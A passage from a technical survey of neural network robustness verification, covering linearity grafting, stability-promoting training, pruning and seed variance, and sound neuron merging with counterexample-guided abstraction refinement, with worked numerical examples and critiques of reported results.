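| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 2/255 | 1.3% → 39.1% | 84.9% → 62.2% |

Chen and colleagues also tested grafting on a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million weights. The original network had so many unstable neurons that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Grafting half the neurons made verification possible, with a verified accuracy of 28.3%, but test accuracy fell from 90.7% to 62.6%.

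Verified accuracy depended heavily on which neurons were grafted. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting the half that mattered least to the output, regardless of stability, gave a verified accuracy of only 2.1%, while grafting the most unstable half gave 38.7%. Ranking neurons by both criteria gave 39.1%, with test accuracy about three points higher than when ranking by instability alone.

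Whether neurons were replaced with a line or with zero mattered less. When Chen and colleagues selected neurons in the same way on the four-layer network but set their outputs to zero, verified accuracy rose from 37.4% to 48.4%. With trained lines it reached 50.4%, and test accuracy was about one point higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from making unstable neurons linear, which setting them to zero also does. The two-point gap is 20 images, and with only one network per method it could partly be chance.

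Grafting also works alongside the sparsity measures of Xiao and colleagues. Adding small-weight pruning raised the four-layer network's verified accuracy from 50.4% to 52.5%, although the share of unstable neurons rose from 5.4% to 5.9%. The share of images that withstood attack also rose by about two points, so the gain in verified accuracy may have come from the network becoming more robust.

### Do some unstable neurons matter more than others?

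Some unstable neurons loosen the bounds more than others, which a simple count doesn't show. Suppose one neuron's weighted sum ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and another's from −2 to 3. Both are unstable, but the two straight lines that enclose the ReLU leave a much wider gap for the second neuron. A large outgoing weight also passes more of that gap to the next layer.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose neurons partly on this basis. They select neurons layer by layer, working backwards from the last hidden layer. A neuron's score is the largest value of |w|·(u − l) over a sample of images and the neurons already selected in the next layer, where w is an outgoing weight. With outgoing weights of 1 and 0.5, the two neurons above would score 0.2 and 2.5. They aim to reduce the network's local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output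 change to input change within the allowed region, so that a small disturbance can change the output less.

On the CIFAR-10 network with 17 million weights, this method reached 32.3% verified accuracy, compared with 9.4% in Han and Kim's own run of the 2022 method. The two networks had similar test accuracy and nearly the same share of unstable neurons, 8.8% and 9.2%, which suggests that verified accuracy depends on which neurons remain unstable. The older method's low figure partly reflects a different trade-off, since Chen and colleagues had reached 28.3% by accepting a much lower test accuracy.

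Han and Kim's most direct test of the score gives it weaker support. On the four-layer network, grafting the neurons with the highest scores gave a verified accuracy of 52.0%, and grafting those with the lowest gave 51.7%. Their method chooses only some of the neurons in each layer by score and the rest by instability, so much of the improvement over the 2022 method may come from other parts of the procedure.

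They also added a loss based on the upper line that encloses an unstable ReLU, which has slope u/(u − l). The slope is near 1 for a neuron that is almost always active and near 0 for one that is almost always inactive, and the loss is meant to push the slope toward 0 or 1. On MNIST, the network trained this way had only 0.25% unstable neurons, compared with 5.05% for the older grafting method combined with the loss of Xiao and colleagues. But its verified accuracy was lower (81.8% compared with 95.3%), it withstood attack on fewer images (86.7% compared with 97.7%), and verification took longer. Stable neurons make it easier to determine whether a network is robust, but a verifier still can't prove robustness where the network isn't robust.

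Certified training, which penalises a network for the worst output that quickly computed bounds allow, shows that stabilising neurons isn't the only way to make a network easier to verify. Han and Kim tested two recent forms of it on the four-layer network, and these reached verified accuracies of 57.0% and 58.3%, compared with 51.6% for grafting without the slope loss. Both of the resulting networks had a larger share of unstable neurons than the grafted network, yet α,β-CROWN verified them faster. Certified training took about three hours, while grafting took 39 minutes and kept about two percentage points more test accuracy.

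### Training neurons to keep the same state

The loss function used by Xiao and colleagues needs bounds for every neuron, and those bounds change with ε. Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid computing them in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024). For each training image x, they look for a nearby image x′ that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, then train the network to reduce that change.

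A neuron is consistent if its weighted sum has the same sign at the images x and x′. The number of consistent neurons changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth substitute, the cosine similarity between a layer's weighted sums at the two images. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists of values point in the same direction. Layers with fewer neurons count for more. A further term keeps the network's outputs similar for the two images.

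The substitute is approximate. If a layer's two weighted sums change from (1, −0.1) to (1, 0.1), the second neuron switches state, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98. The search for x′ can also miss an image that would switch a neuron. Neither weakness affects the proof, because the verifier computes its own bounds after training.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds per image. On a network with about two million weights, tested at ε = 0.2, their method's verified accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 1.5% for the training loss of Xiao and colleagues. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved nothing, even though over half of the network's neurons were stable. Going by its layer sizes, the network has 48,064 ReLUs, so more than 20,000 were still unstable, which can leave far too many cases to check.

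The comparison probably makes the older method look weaker than it is. In the 2024 tests at ε = 0.3, the older loss gave a verified accuracy of 7.0% on the smallest MNIST network, and the new method gave 60.1%. Xiao and colleagues reported 80.7% in 2018 with the same ε, time limit and layer sizes. They combined their loss with L1 regularisation and both kinds of pruning, and accepted a test accuracy about 1.5 points lower.

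On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared networks with similar test accuracy. For their smallest architecture, at about 69% test accuracy, the new method verified 46.0% of images and the older loss verified 44.5%. At 75% accuracy, the figures were 33.0% and 1.5%, so the new method had a large advantage only at the higher accuracy.

More stable neurons did not always lead to more proofs. In a smaller test with 50 queries, strengthening the consistency term raised the share of stable neurons from 5% to 61% and the share of queries proved from zero to 34%. Strengthening it further raised the share of stable neurons to 74% and halved the average query time, but the share of queries proved fell to 32% and test accuracy fell from 70% to 66%.

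A simpler option is to change a neuron's bias. If a weighted sum ranges from −0.2 to 1, adding 0.2 to the bias moves the range to [0, 1.2] and makes the neuron stably active. *Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder, Duong and Dwyer, 2024) uses this idea. According to Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the method shifts the biases of unstable neurons during training, so the other weights can adjust. It also prunes inactive or unstable neurons that have little effect on the network's performance.

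### Finding stable neurons during the search

All of these methods change the network and usually make it somewhat less accurate. A verifier can instead look for neurons that become stable as it divides the query into cases. In the two-neuron example with x in [−1, 2], exactly one neuron is active whenever x isn't zero, so a single split makes both stable.

NeuralSAT, a verifier that Duong and others introduced in 2024, organises this search like a modern solver for logical formulas. It represents each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable, fixes these variables one at a time, and computes bounds to check whether a violation is still possible. If not, it records the combination of states that ruled the violation out, so it can skip other branches that contain it.

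Duong and colleagues extended NeuralSAT into VeriStable, which also recomputes the neurons' bounds during the search to find which neurons the current assumptions have made stable. They illustrate it on a network with four hidden neurons. The first bounds put one neuron's weighted sum between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is stably active and only three neurons may still need splitting. VeriStable then splits another neuron and finds that its inactive case can't contain a violation, so the rest of the search can treat that neuron as active.

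Because VeriStable doesn't change the weights, its proofs apply to the original network, and the network loses no accuracy. But VeriStable can only use the stability it finds, so a network with thousands of unstable neurons may need many splits before enough of them become stable. Duong and colleagues report that VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, but it also explores branches in parallel and restarts searches that get stuck, so only part of that gain comes from detecting stable neurons.

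## Does pruning still help the strongest verifiers?

The verifiers in the 2020 slimming experiment couldn't solve any query on an unpruned network with 112 hidden neurons. β-CROWN, released a year later, can handle networks with tens of thousands, so pruning might have helped it little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* by pruning seven-layer convolutional networks and running β-CROWN on 200 test images from each of Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

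The CIFAR-10 network has about 76,000 ReLUs, judging by its layer sizes, and was the largest that Li and colleagues could verify on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In the later journal version, they give its size as 6.7 million parameters, but the layers they list add up to about 670,000, so the published figure is probably ten times too high.

They compared slimming with several kinds of weight pruning, including HYDRA, a 2020 method that learns which weights to keep by minimising a robustness loss. In each round of weight pruning, they removed 20% of the remaining convolutional weights, reset the others to the values they had before training, and trained the network again. Sixteen rounds leave 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of the convolutional weights. They didn't prune the fully connected layers, which hold nearly a third of the weights, so even the sparsest CIFAR-10 network kept about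 a third of its weights overall. Resetting the weights worked better than fine-tuning, which tended to make accuracy collapse by the third round.

### Why fewer weights give tighter bounds

Interval arithmetic can describe the inputs to a layer by their centres μ and radii r, so that each input lies between μ − r and μ + r. For the layer's weighted sums, the new centres and radii are

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r,

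where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The second formula extends to a whole layer the limit given earlier for one neuron, whose weighted sum can shift by at most the total of |w|·r over its inputs. Deleting a weight removes one term from that total, so the radius can shrink or stay the same but can't grow.

The effect compounds across layers because ReLU never widens an interval. If pruning cut the radius by 10% at each of seven layers, the final radius would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what it was.

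Deleting a weight can make a neuron unstable even when it narrows the interval, because it also moves the interval's centre. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the weighted sum x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.05 lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so the neuron is stably active. Without the smaller weight, the sum is x₁ − 1.05, which lies between −0.15 and 0.05. This interval is a third shorter but contains zero, so the neuron is unstable. Chen and colleagues also point out that sparse weights don't necessarily make neurons stable, especially in convolutional networks.

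The tighter bounds in β-CROWN also lack this guarantee, because they can account for terms that cancel. In the earlier example, z + 2 and 2 − z always add up to 4. Deleting the second term leaves z + 2, which ranges from 2 to 3 for z in [0, 1], so the bounds become wider. The formula also assumes that the surviving weights stay the same, but Li and colleagues retrained after every round, which can make those weights larger. The interval argument gives a reason to expect tighter bounds from pruning, but an experiment is needed to check whether they appear.

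### A stability loss for networks with batch normalisation

Li and colleagues also tried to make pruned networks more stable. The stability loss of Xiao and colleagues, −tanh(1 + l·u), worked poorly here because the pruned networks needed batch normalisation to train well. Batch normalisation multiplies a neuron's range by a scale factor γ, so training can lower the loss by shrinking γ without making the neuron stable.

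Suppose a neuron has γ = 1 and a weighted sum between −1 and 2 after normalisation. Its loss is −tanh(1 − 2) ≈ 0.76. If training divides γ and the shift β by ten, the range becomes −0.1 to 0.2 and the loss falls to −tanh(1 − 0.02) ≈ −0.75. The loss is now most of the way to its minimum of −1, but the neuron is just as unstable as before.

Their normalised stability loss divides out the scale:

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

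In the example, l·u/γ² is −2 both before and after the change, so the loss stays at 0.76. Training also blocks the gradient from this loss to γ, so batch normalisation can work as usual.

The division also makes the loss depend on how important a channel is. With the range −0.1 to 0.2, the loss is 0.76 for a neuron with γ = 0.1 and −0.75 for one with γ = 1. The loss therefore most affects neurons with small scale factors, which slimming would treat as dispensable, and has little effect on the others.

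The original loss did lower instability, measured by summing −l·u over all neurons, but it led to fewer proofs. With certified training on CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning reached a verified accuracy of 50.1% with no stability loss, 46.3% with the original loss and 51.2% with the normalised one. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to the loss interfering with batch normalisation, which harmed training in general.

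### Adversarial training and certified training

The benefit of pruning depended strongly on whether Li and colleagues had used adversarial or certified training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the main results were:

| Training | Pruning | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | None | 82.4% | 1.5% | 278.9 s |
| Adversarial | Magnitude | 62.2% | 23.5% | 135.3 s |
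| Adversarial | Magnitude, normalised loss | 60.7% | 25.0% | 131.2 s |
| Adversarial | Slimming | 56.9% | 26.0% | 72.9 s |
| Certified | None | 54.1% | 43.0% | 6.68 s |
| Certified | Magnitude | 61.0% | 50.1% | 6.65 s |
| Certified | Magnitude, normalised loss | 62.2% | 51.2% | 6.06 s |
| Certified | Slimming | 59.2% | 47.5% | 5.65 s |

β-CROWN proved almost nothing about the adversarially trained network before pruning. Its searches took 278.9 seconds on average, close to the 300-second limit, so most must have run for more than 250 seconds. After slimming, which kept 35% of the channels, at most about a quarter of the searches can have timed out. Verified accuracy rose to 26.0%, but test accuracy fell by 25.5 points.

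Accuracy under attack also fell, from 68.6% to 49.6%. This figure is an upper limit on the share of images for which the network is robust, and verified accuracy is a lower limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed and the verifier might fail to prove robustness that exists. The true share was therefore between roughly 1.5% and 68.6% for the unpruned network, and between 26.0% and 49.6% for the slimmed one. Slimming made robustness easier to determine, but it may have made the network less robust.

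Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to increased stability. The share of unstable neurons generally fell as they pruned more, and a network with no unstable neurons is a linear function throughout the allowed region, which limits what it can learn. Test accuracy fell much less on easier datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, magnitude pruning with the normalised loss raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 41.5% and lowered test accuracy by four points. On SVHN, HYDRA raised verified accuracy from 2.0% to 41.5% and lowered test accuracy by 3.6 points.

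Certified training avoided this trade-off. Magnitude pruning with the normalised loss raised verified accuracy by 8.2 points and test accuracy by 8.1. Verification time hardly changed, because β-CROWN was already fast on these networks. The gain seems to come from a better network rather than from fewer timeouts. One plausible reason is that certified training penalises loose bounds, and a network with tighter bounds can satisfy the penalty with less loss of accuracy.

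Training method mattered more than pruning. The slimmed adversarial network and the unpruned certified network had similar test accuracy (56.9% and 54.1%), but verified accuracy was 26.0% for the adversarial network and 43.0% for the certified one. Someone who needs proofs and can retrain the network would do better to start with certified training and then prune.

The gains were smaller for larger disturbances. At ε = 8/255, the same combination of certified training, magnitude pruning and normalised loss raised verified accuracy from 29.3% to 31.5% and test accuracy from 36.1% to 39.0%.

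Weight pruning usually gave higher verified accuracy than slimming after certified training, but slimming saves more computation because it removes whole channels. In tests with CROWN, a faster incomplete verifier, removing about 30% of the channels halved the running time for networks with certified training and cut it by 60–80% for those with adversarial training. It also reduced memory use, and β-CROWN often can't run on a larger network because it needs too much memory.

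Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, apply a related idea to changes in brightness and contrast. They score each neuron by how steadily it responds to such changes and remove those with low scores, reasoning that excess neurons loosen the bounds. They report better certification and efficiency than their baselines on a task that locates key points in images. Most of the other experiments here test a different kind of disturbance, in which every pixel can vary independently.

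### Certified lottery tickets

Resetting and retraining comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, called a winning ticket, that would learn equally well if trained alone from the same starting weights. Li and colleagues define a certified lottery ticket as one that matches the full network in both test accuracy and verified accuracy.

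Under certified training at ε = 2/255, every method in the main comparison found at least one ticket on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. One CIFAR-10 ticket kept only 13% of its convolutional weights, yet beat the full network by about seven points on both measures. The evidence was weaker at ε = 8/255, where only magnitude pruning with the normalised loss matched the full network on both measures. The other methods fell 0.2 to 2.6 points short in test accuracy. The first version of the paper claimed to demonstrate that such tickets exist, while the journal version describes their "possible existence".

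A ticket may also beat the full network by seven points because certified training worked badly on a network of that size. An ordinary network that starts with fewer channels would be a useful comparison, since Cacciola and colleagues found that training a small network from the start gave most of the speedup that pruning did.

A pruning method also did not need to target robustness to do well. Li and colleagues reran HYDRA's published code on SVHN with certified training, pruning once and then fine-tuning. Simple magnitude pruning had higher verified accuracy than HYDRA at all three pruning levels, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. After adversarial training, however, HYDRA did much better on SVHN, with 41.5% compared with 31.0% for magnitude pruning.

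### How much of the gain could be chance?

Li and colleagues verified every network that the repeated pruning produced and reported the one with the highest verified accuracy. They chose it using the same 200 images as the reported result, which gave pruning an advantage that the unpruned network did not have. If 16 networks differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would on average score about 5 points above the mean.

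This probably explains only part of the gain with certified training. In those experiments, Li and colleagues trained with five random seeds and averaged the results of each pruning round before choosing a round. They also tried choosing the best round separately for each seed, which makes lucky results more likely to be selected. That raised the reported CIFAR-10 figures by only 0.2 to 2.3 points, while the best method gained about 8 points over the unpruned network. A second form of certified training gave a similar improvement, from 43.5% to 54.0%.

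The adversarial results come from a single seed. Their general direction is still convincing, because all nine pruning methods raised verified accuracy by at least 12.5 points on all three datasets. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, since Slimming's one-point lead on CIFAR-10 amounts to two images.

### Ten seeds instead of one

Le and Cao examined pruning with more seeds and a newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026), the first version of their paper on variation between seeds. They used MNIST and a NASA dataset of Martian surface images, where the task is to detect frost.

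For each dataset they trained ten small residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the convolutional weights by magnitude and retrained until test accuracy again reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. This produced 90 networks per dataset. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with five minutes for each. The table gives the average number of images proved robust and the standard deviation across the ten networks:

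| Convolutional weights removed | MNIST, ε = 0.007 | Mars frost, ε = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 77.3 ± 6.0 |
| 20% | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 77.6 ± 7.4 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 79.8 ± 3.6 |
| 70% | 33.6 ± 26.7 | 82.1 ± 2.1 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 81.4 ± 4.2 |

Le and Cao concluded that pruning had a non-linear effect and that the best amount differed between datasets, at 40–50% for MNIST and 70–80% for the Mars images. But the apparent benefit on MNIST could easily be chance. Removing 40% of the weights gave a 5.4-point gain, with a standard error of about 12.5 points if the ten networks in each group are treated as independent.

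The harm from heavy pruning on MNIST is much clearer. Removing 80% of the weights lowered the average by 37.7 points, more than three times the standard error. On the Mars images, the best gain at ε = 0.0003 was 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 2. That looks more promising, but Le and Cao tried eight pruning levels and six values of ε, and the unpruned networks had the highest average at ε = 0.0008.

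The harm from pruning on MNIST seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that very sparse networks were the easiest to verify after adversarial training. A likely reason is that Le and Cao retrained every network to the same test accuracy, while much of the gain in the 2022 adversarial experiments on CIFAR-10 came with a large loss of accuracy. α,β-CROWN could also already prove robustness for most images on many of the unpruned MNIST networks, so pruning had less to improve.

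In the current version, retitled *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao drop the claim about pruning and study how much certified robustness varies between seeds. They surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and found that the two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. None of the papers reported how uncertain its results were. The standard deviation of 28.9 points on MNIST was significantly larger than both improvements. The largest standard deviation on the Mars images, 11.8 points, was significantly larger than 8.5 but not than 9.85.

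This comparison shows why readers need to know the spread of a paper's results before they can judge a gain of a few points. The surveyed improvements may still be real. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained specifically for certified robustness may vary less. An average over several seeds also has a smaller error than a single run.

Le and Cao then verified the same networks on a second set of images. On MNIST, the two sets of scores had correlations of at least 96.6%, so some seeds did produce networks that were much easier to verify. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, and a network that did well on one set often did only moderately well on the other. A developer could therefore train ten MNIST networks and deploy the one with the most proofs, but would need to test a similar choice for Mars frost on fresh images to check that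 it wasn't just luck.

Le and Cao did not test how this variation affects single-seed pruning comparisons, but the effect can be inferred from these figures. If two networks come from groups with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 41 points. A single pair could then show a 20-point gain or loss even if pruning had no effect on average. An experiment would need about 104 networks in each group for an 8-point gain to equal two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 6 points, as on the Mars images at ε = 0.0003, five per group would be enough.

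The MNIST spread doesn't apply equally to every experiment. Scores have little room to vary when almost every proof fails, and Le and Cao's MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 4.3 points where the average was 2.1%. The unpruned adversarial networks of Li and colleagues also scored near zero, with verified accuracies of 1.5% to 2.0% on all three datasets. Another seed would probably have given similar scores, so the rise after pruning is hard to attribute to luck. Luck could much more easily explain a difference between two pruned networks, because their scores lie in the middle of the range.

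### Can pruning make a network less robust?

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, offer a general argument that would seem to make these comparisons less important. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn reward. An attacker alters the policy's observations by up to ε at each step, and the robustness gap is the reward this costs. Pedley and colleagues prove that

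robustness gap ≤ K · L · ε.

Here K is a constant that depends on the rewards and the type of policy. L is an upper limit on how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input. For activations such as ReLU, L is the product of one number per layer, which measures the size of that layer's weight matrix, for example as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these numbers, so it can't increase L or the bound.

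The theorem applies only to the bound, so the real gap can still grow. For example, let y = ReLU(x) − 0.9·ReLU(x), with each ReLU as a separate neuron. For positive x, the two terms nearly cancel, so changing the input by 1 changes the output by only 0.1. Deleting the smaller outgoing weight leaves y = ReLU(x), which changes by 1. The pruned network is ten times as sensitive, even though L has fallen from about 1.90 to 1.41.

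Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. They also give a sharper local bound, which pruning doesn't always improve. Like the interval formula, the theorem applies to a fixed set of weights, so training after pruning can make L larger again. Even where the bound improves, the policy may perform badly. For example, deleting every weight makes L zero, but the policy's output then no longer depends on its observations.

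The experiments measured reward under four kinds of attack and didn't use a verifier to prove robustness. The researchers trained small policies, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, to control three simulated bodies: Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They used five seeds and four ways of choosing which weights to remove. For each combination, they reported the pruning level with the best average of normal reward and reward under attack.

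At those levels, average reward under attack was 13% to 37% higher than without pruning in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, a variant of magnitude pruning on Walker2d, it was 10% lower. Random pruning had the highest average on all three bodies, although Pedley and colleagues found it the least reliable method across pruning levels. They also report that robustness on Walker2d collapsed once pruning went past 50%. Measured robustness can therefore fall even though removing weights can't raise the theorem's bound.

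As in the experiments of Li and colleagues, choosing the best pruning level after seeing the results biases the comparison in favour of pruning. The worst of the five seeds, however, earned less under attack than the unpruned baseline in 7 of the 12 combinations, and in the worst case it earned 22% as much.

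## How can merged neurons yield a proof about the original network?

Elboher and colleagues merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Any upper limit proved for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. This is useful when the original network has to stay in use, because a proof about a pruned version isn't enough in that case.

The errors from merging must all shift the output in the same direction. This is difficult in an ordinary network because raising one neuron's value can raise the output along some paths and lower it along others, so rounding the neuron either up or down is unsafe. Elboher and colleagues therefore first rewrite the network so that raising any hidden neuron's value can move the output in only one direction.

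### Reducing the query to one output

This requires a network with a single output. An ACAS Xu network has five, one score for each advice, and it gives the advice with the lowest score. To check whether advice j can score as low as advice i, we can define a new output z = yᵢ − yⱼ and check whether z can reach zero. Like the original outputs, z is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so it adds no ReLU.

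To check all four alternatives at once, we can add one ReLU for each and sum them, as in the earlier example with three outputs. Elboher and colleagues describe the number of added neurons as typically negligible. That is fair for ACAS Xu, but they don't measure the overhead, which grows with the number of outputs. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 999 extra ReLUs or 999 separate queries. Merging the extra ReLUs would save neurons, but each merged neuron would have to cover the worst case for several classes, which loosens the bound.

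### Sorting neurons into four classes

Elboher and colleagues call a neuron "inc" if raising its value, with the rest of its layer held fixed, raises the output, and "dec" if lowering its value raises the output. "Raises" here includes leaving the output unchanged, because a ReLU can be inactive. They also call a neuron "pos" if its outgoing weights are all positive and "neg" if they are all negative.

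Most neurons fit none of these descriptions at first. The rewriting starts at the output, which is inc by definition, and works backwards one layer at a time. It replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Every copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as the original neuron, but it keeps only the outgoing weights that belong to its class:

| Class | Outgoing weights it keeps | Effect of raising the neuron | Incoming weight after a merge |
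|---|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | Positive, to inc neurons | Output rises or stays the same | Larger of the two |
| neg, inc | Negative, to dec neurons | Output rises or stays the same | Larger of the two |
| pos, dec | Positive, to dec neurons | Output falls or stays the same | Smaller of the two |
| neg, dec | Negative, to inc neurons | Output falls or stays the same | Smaller of the two |

Raising a "neg, inc" neuron raises the output even though it lowers the neurons it feeds, because those are dec neurons and lowering them raises the output.

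Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, give an example of a neuron with three outgoing weights: 2 to an inc neuron, 4 to a dec neuron and −1 to another inc neuron. The four-class scheme splits this neuron into three. The "pos, inc" copy keeps the 2, the "pos, dec" copy keeps the 4, and the "neg, dec" copy keeps the −1. Each neuron in the next layer receives what it received before, so the network's output is unchanged for every input.

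The method therefore begins by expanding the network to up to four times its original size. For ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons become as many as 1,200. The copies of a neuron are always active or inactive together, so they add no new combinations of states. But a verifier that doesn't use this fact may split each copy into active and inactive cases separately.

Liu, Xing and colleagues show that half of this growth is unnecessary. A safe merge depends only on whether the neurons are inc or dec, so the copies that keep the 4 and the −1 can be a single dec neuron. With two classes instead of four, the network at most doubles in size.

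### The merging rule

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and the same class. Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the two old weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights if the neurons are inc and the smaller if they are dec. Elboher and colleagues leave biases out for simplicity, while Liu, Xing and colleagues treat them like incoming weights.

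Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], and the network is

a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), b = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), y = a + 2b.

Both neurons have positive weights to the output, so both are "pos, inc" and can merge. The larger weight from x₁ is 2, the larger weight from x₂ is −2, and the outgoing weights add up to 3. The merged network is

y′ = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

Both neurons reach their maximum at (1, 0), where a = 1 and b = 2, so the maximum of y is 5. The maximum of y′ is 6, at the same point. If the property is y ≤ 7, the verifier can prove it on the merged network, which has one unstable neuron instead of two, and the proof also holds for the original.

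Elboher and colleagues omit the proof that merging never lowers the output, but the argument is short. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the values coming from the previous layer, all of them at least zero, and let pₖ and qₖ be the weights from uₖ to two inc neurons. Then

Σ max(pₖ, qₖ)·uₖ ≥ Σ pₖuₖ and Σ max(pₖ, qₖ)·uₖ ≥ Σ qₖuₖ.

ReLU preserves order, so the merged neuron's value m is at least as large as the old values v and v′. Each neuron in the next layer had weights r and s from the two old neurons and now has weight r + s from the merged one. If r and s are positive, (r + s)·m ≥ r·v + s·v′, so the next neuron receives at least as much as before. Since "pos, inc" neurons feed only inc neurons, this is an inc neuron, and the output can't fall. If r and s are negative, the inequality reverses and the next neuron receives no more than before, but it is then a dec neuron, so the output still can't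 fall.

For dec neurons, taking the smaller incoming weights makes m no larger than either v or v′, and the same argument works in reverse. The merged neuron stays in the same class as the two it replaced, so it can be merged again, and each further merge raises the output or leaves it unchanged.

The argument does not depend on the input condition P, so the merged network's output is an upper bound on the original's for all non-negative inputs. The same merged network can therefore be reused for many queries about that output. However, the bound is looser than it could be, because a proof about a small region needs the bound to hold only in that region.

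### Inputs that can be negative

The values uₖ have to be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. ReLU guarantees this for every hidden layer after the first, but the first hidden layer receives the network's own inputs, which may be negative. If x₂ can be −1 in the example, then at (0, −1) the original gives a = 2, b = 3 and y = 8, while the merged network gives 3·ReLU(2) = 6. A proof that the merged output never exceeds 7 would therefore not hold for the original.

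*Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) merges neurons differently, using intervals as weights, but faces the same obstacle. It proves that merging layer by layer can be unsound for activation functions that produce both positive and negative values.

Elboher and colleagues mention non-negativity only in a figure caption, where the inputs to the merged neurons are ReLU outputs. They give no rule for negative network inputs. The ACAS Xu inputs include angles, which can be negative, and the researchers don't explain how the tool handled them.

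*Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (2022) discusses three remedies for a different merging method that also work here. One is to shift inputs that have known limits. If x₂ lies in [−1, 1], then t = x₂ + 1 lies in [0, 2]. The two neurons become ReLU(x₁ − 2t + 2) and ReLU(2x₁ − 3t + 3), and merging them gives 3·ReLU(2x₁ − 2t + 3). At the problem point, x₁ = 0 and t = 0, so the merged output is 9, which is above 8.

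Another remedy is to put an extra ReLU layer in front of the network. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), this layer can pass on the positive and negative parts of each input separately without losing information. This requires ten ReLUs for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but over 6,000 for a colour image with 3,072 input values.

The simplest remedy is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged. That layer then doesn't need splitting into classes either, so in an ACAS Xu network it stays at 50 neurons.

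### Checking and refining in a loop

The one-sided guarantee settles a query only when the merged network satisfies the property. Suppose the property in the example is y ≤ 5.5. The merged network violates it at (1, 0), where y′ = 6, but the original network outputs 5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the merged neuron restores a and b, and the verifier can then prove the property because y never exceeds 5.

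Elboher and colleagues automate this with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a technique that researchers had long used to verify conventional hardware and software. Later papers call their tool CEGAR-NN. It works as follows:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
2. Run a verifier on it. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for the original, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, run the original network on the counterexample. If it violates the property there too, the counterexample is real, and the loop ends.
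4. If the counterexample is spurious, split one or more merged neurons and return to step 2.

Running the original network on one input takes almost no time, so step 2 accounts for nearly all of the runtime. The verifier needs no modification, but the loop is complete only if the verifier is complete.

A counterexample can be spurious even when the property is false. For example, the original network violates the property y ≤ 4.5 at (1, 0), but the verifier may return (0.8, 0), where y′ = 4.8 and y = 4. The loop then has to refine the abstract network even though a real counterexample was nearby.

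The loop always ends, because there are only finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case it undoes all of them and verifies the fully split network, which can be up to four times the size of the original. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which every merge has to be undone. The network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), which never exceeds 714 for x in [20, 21]. Merging gives 7·ReLU(10x), which is at least 1,400 on that interval. To prove that the output stays below 800, the loop has to restore the original network, so the time spent on the merged one is wasted.

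Splitting also needs care, because undoing merges in an arbitrary order can produce a network that is no longer an upper bound. Within one layer, the weights of a merged network depend only on which neurons are grouped together. Elboher and colleagues state this for merged networks in general, but Liu, Xing and colleagues found that the order matters when merges take place in neighbouring layers. Suppose two neurons have weights 1 and 3 to one inc neuron in the next layer, and weights 2 and 1 to another. Merging the earlier pair first gives sums of 4 and 3, and merging the later pair then keeps the larger, 4. Merging the later pair first gives maxima of 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Both results are valid upper bounds, but they are different networks, so the tool has to rebuild the weights in a consistent order when it splits neurons.

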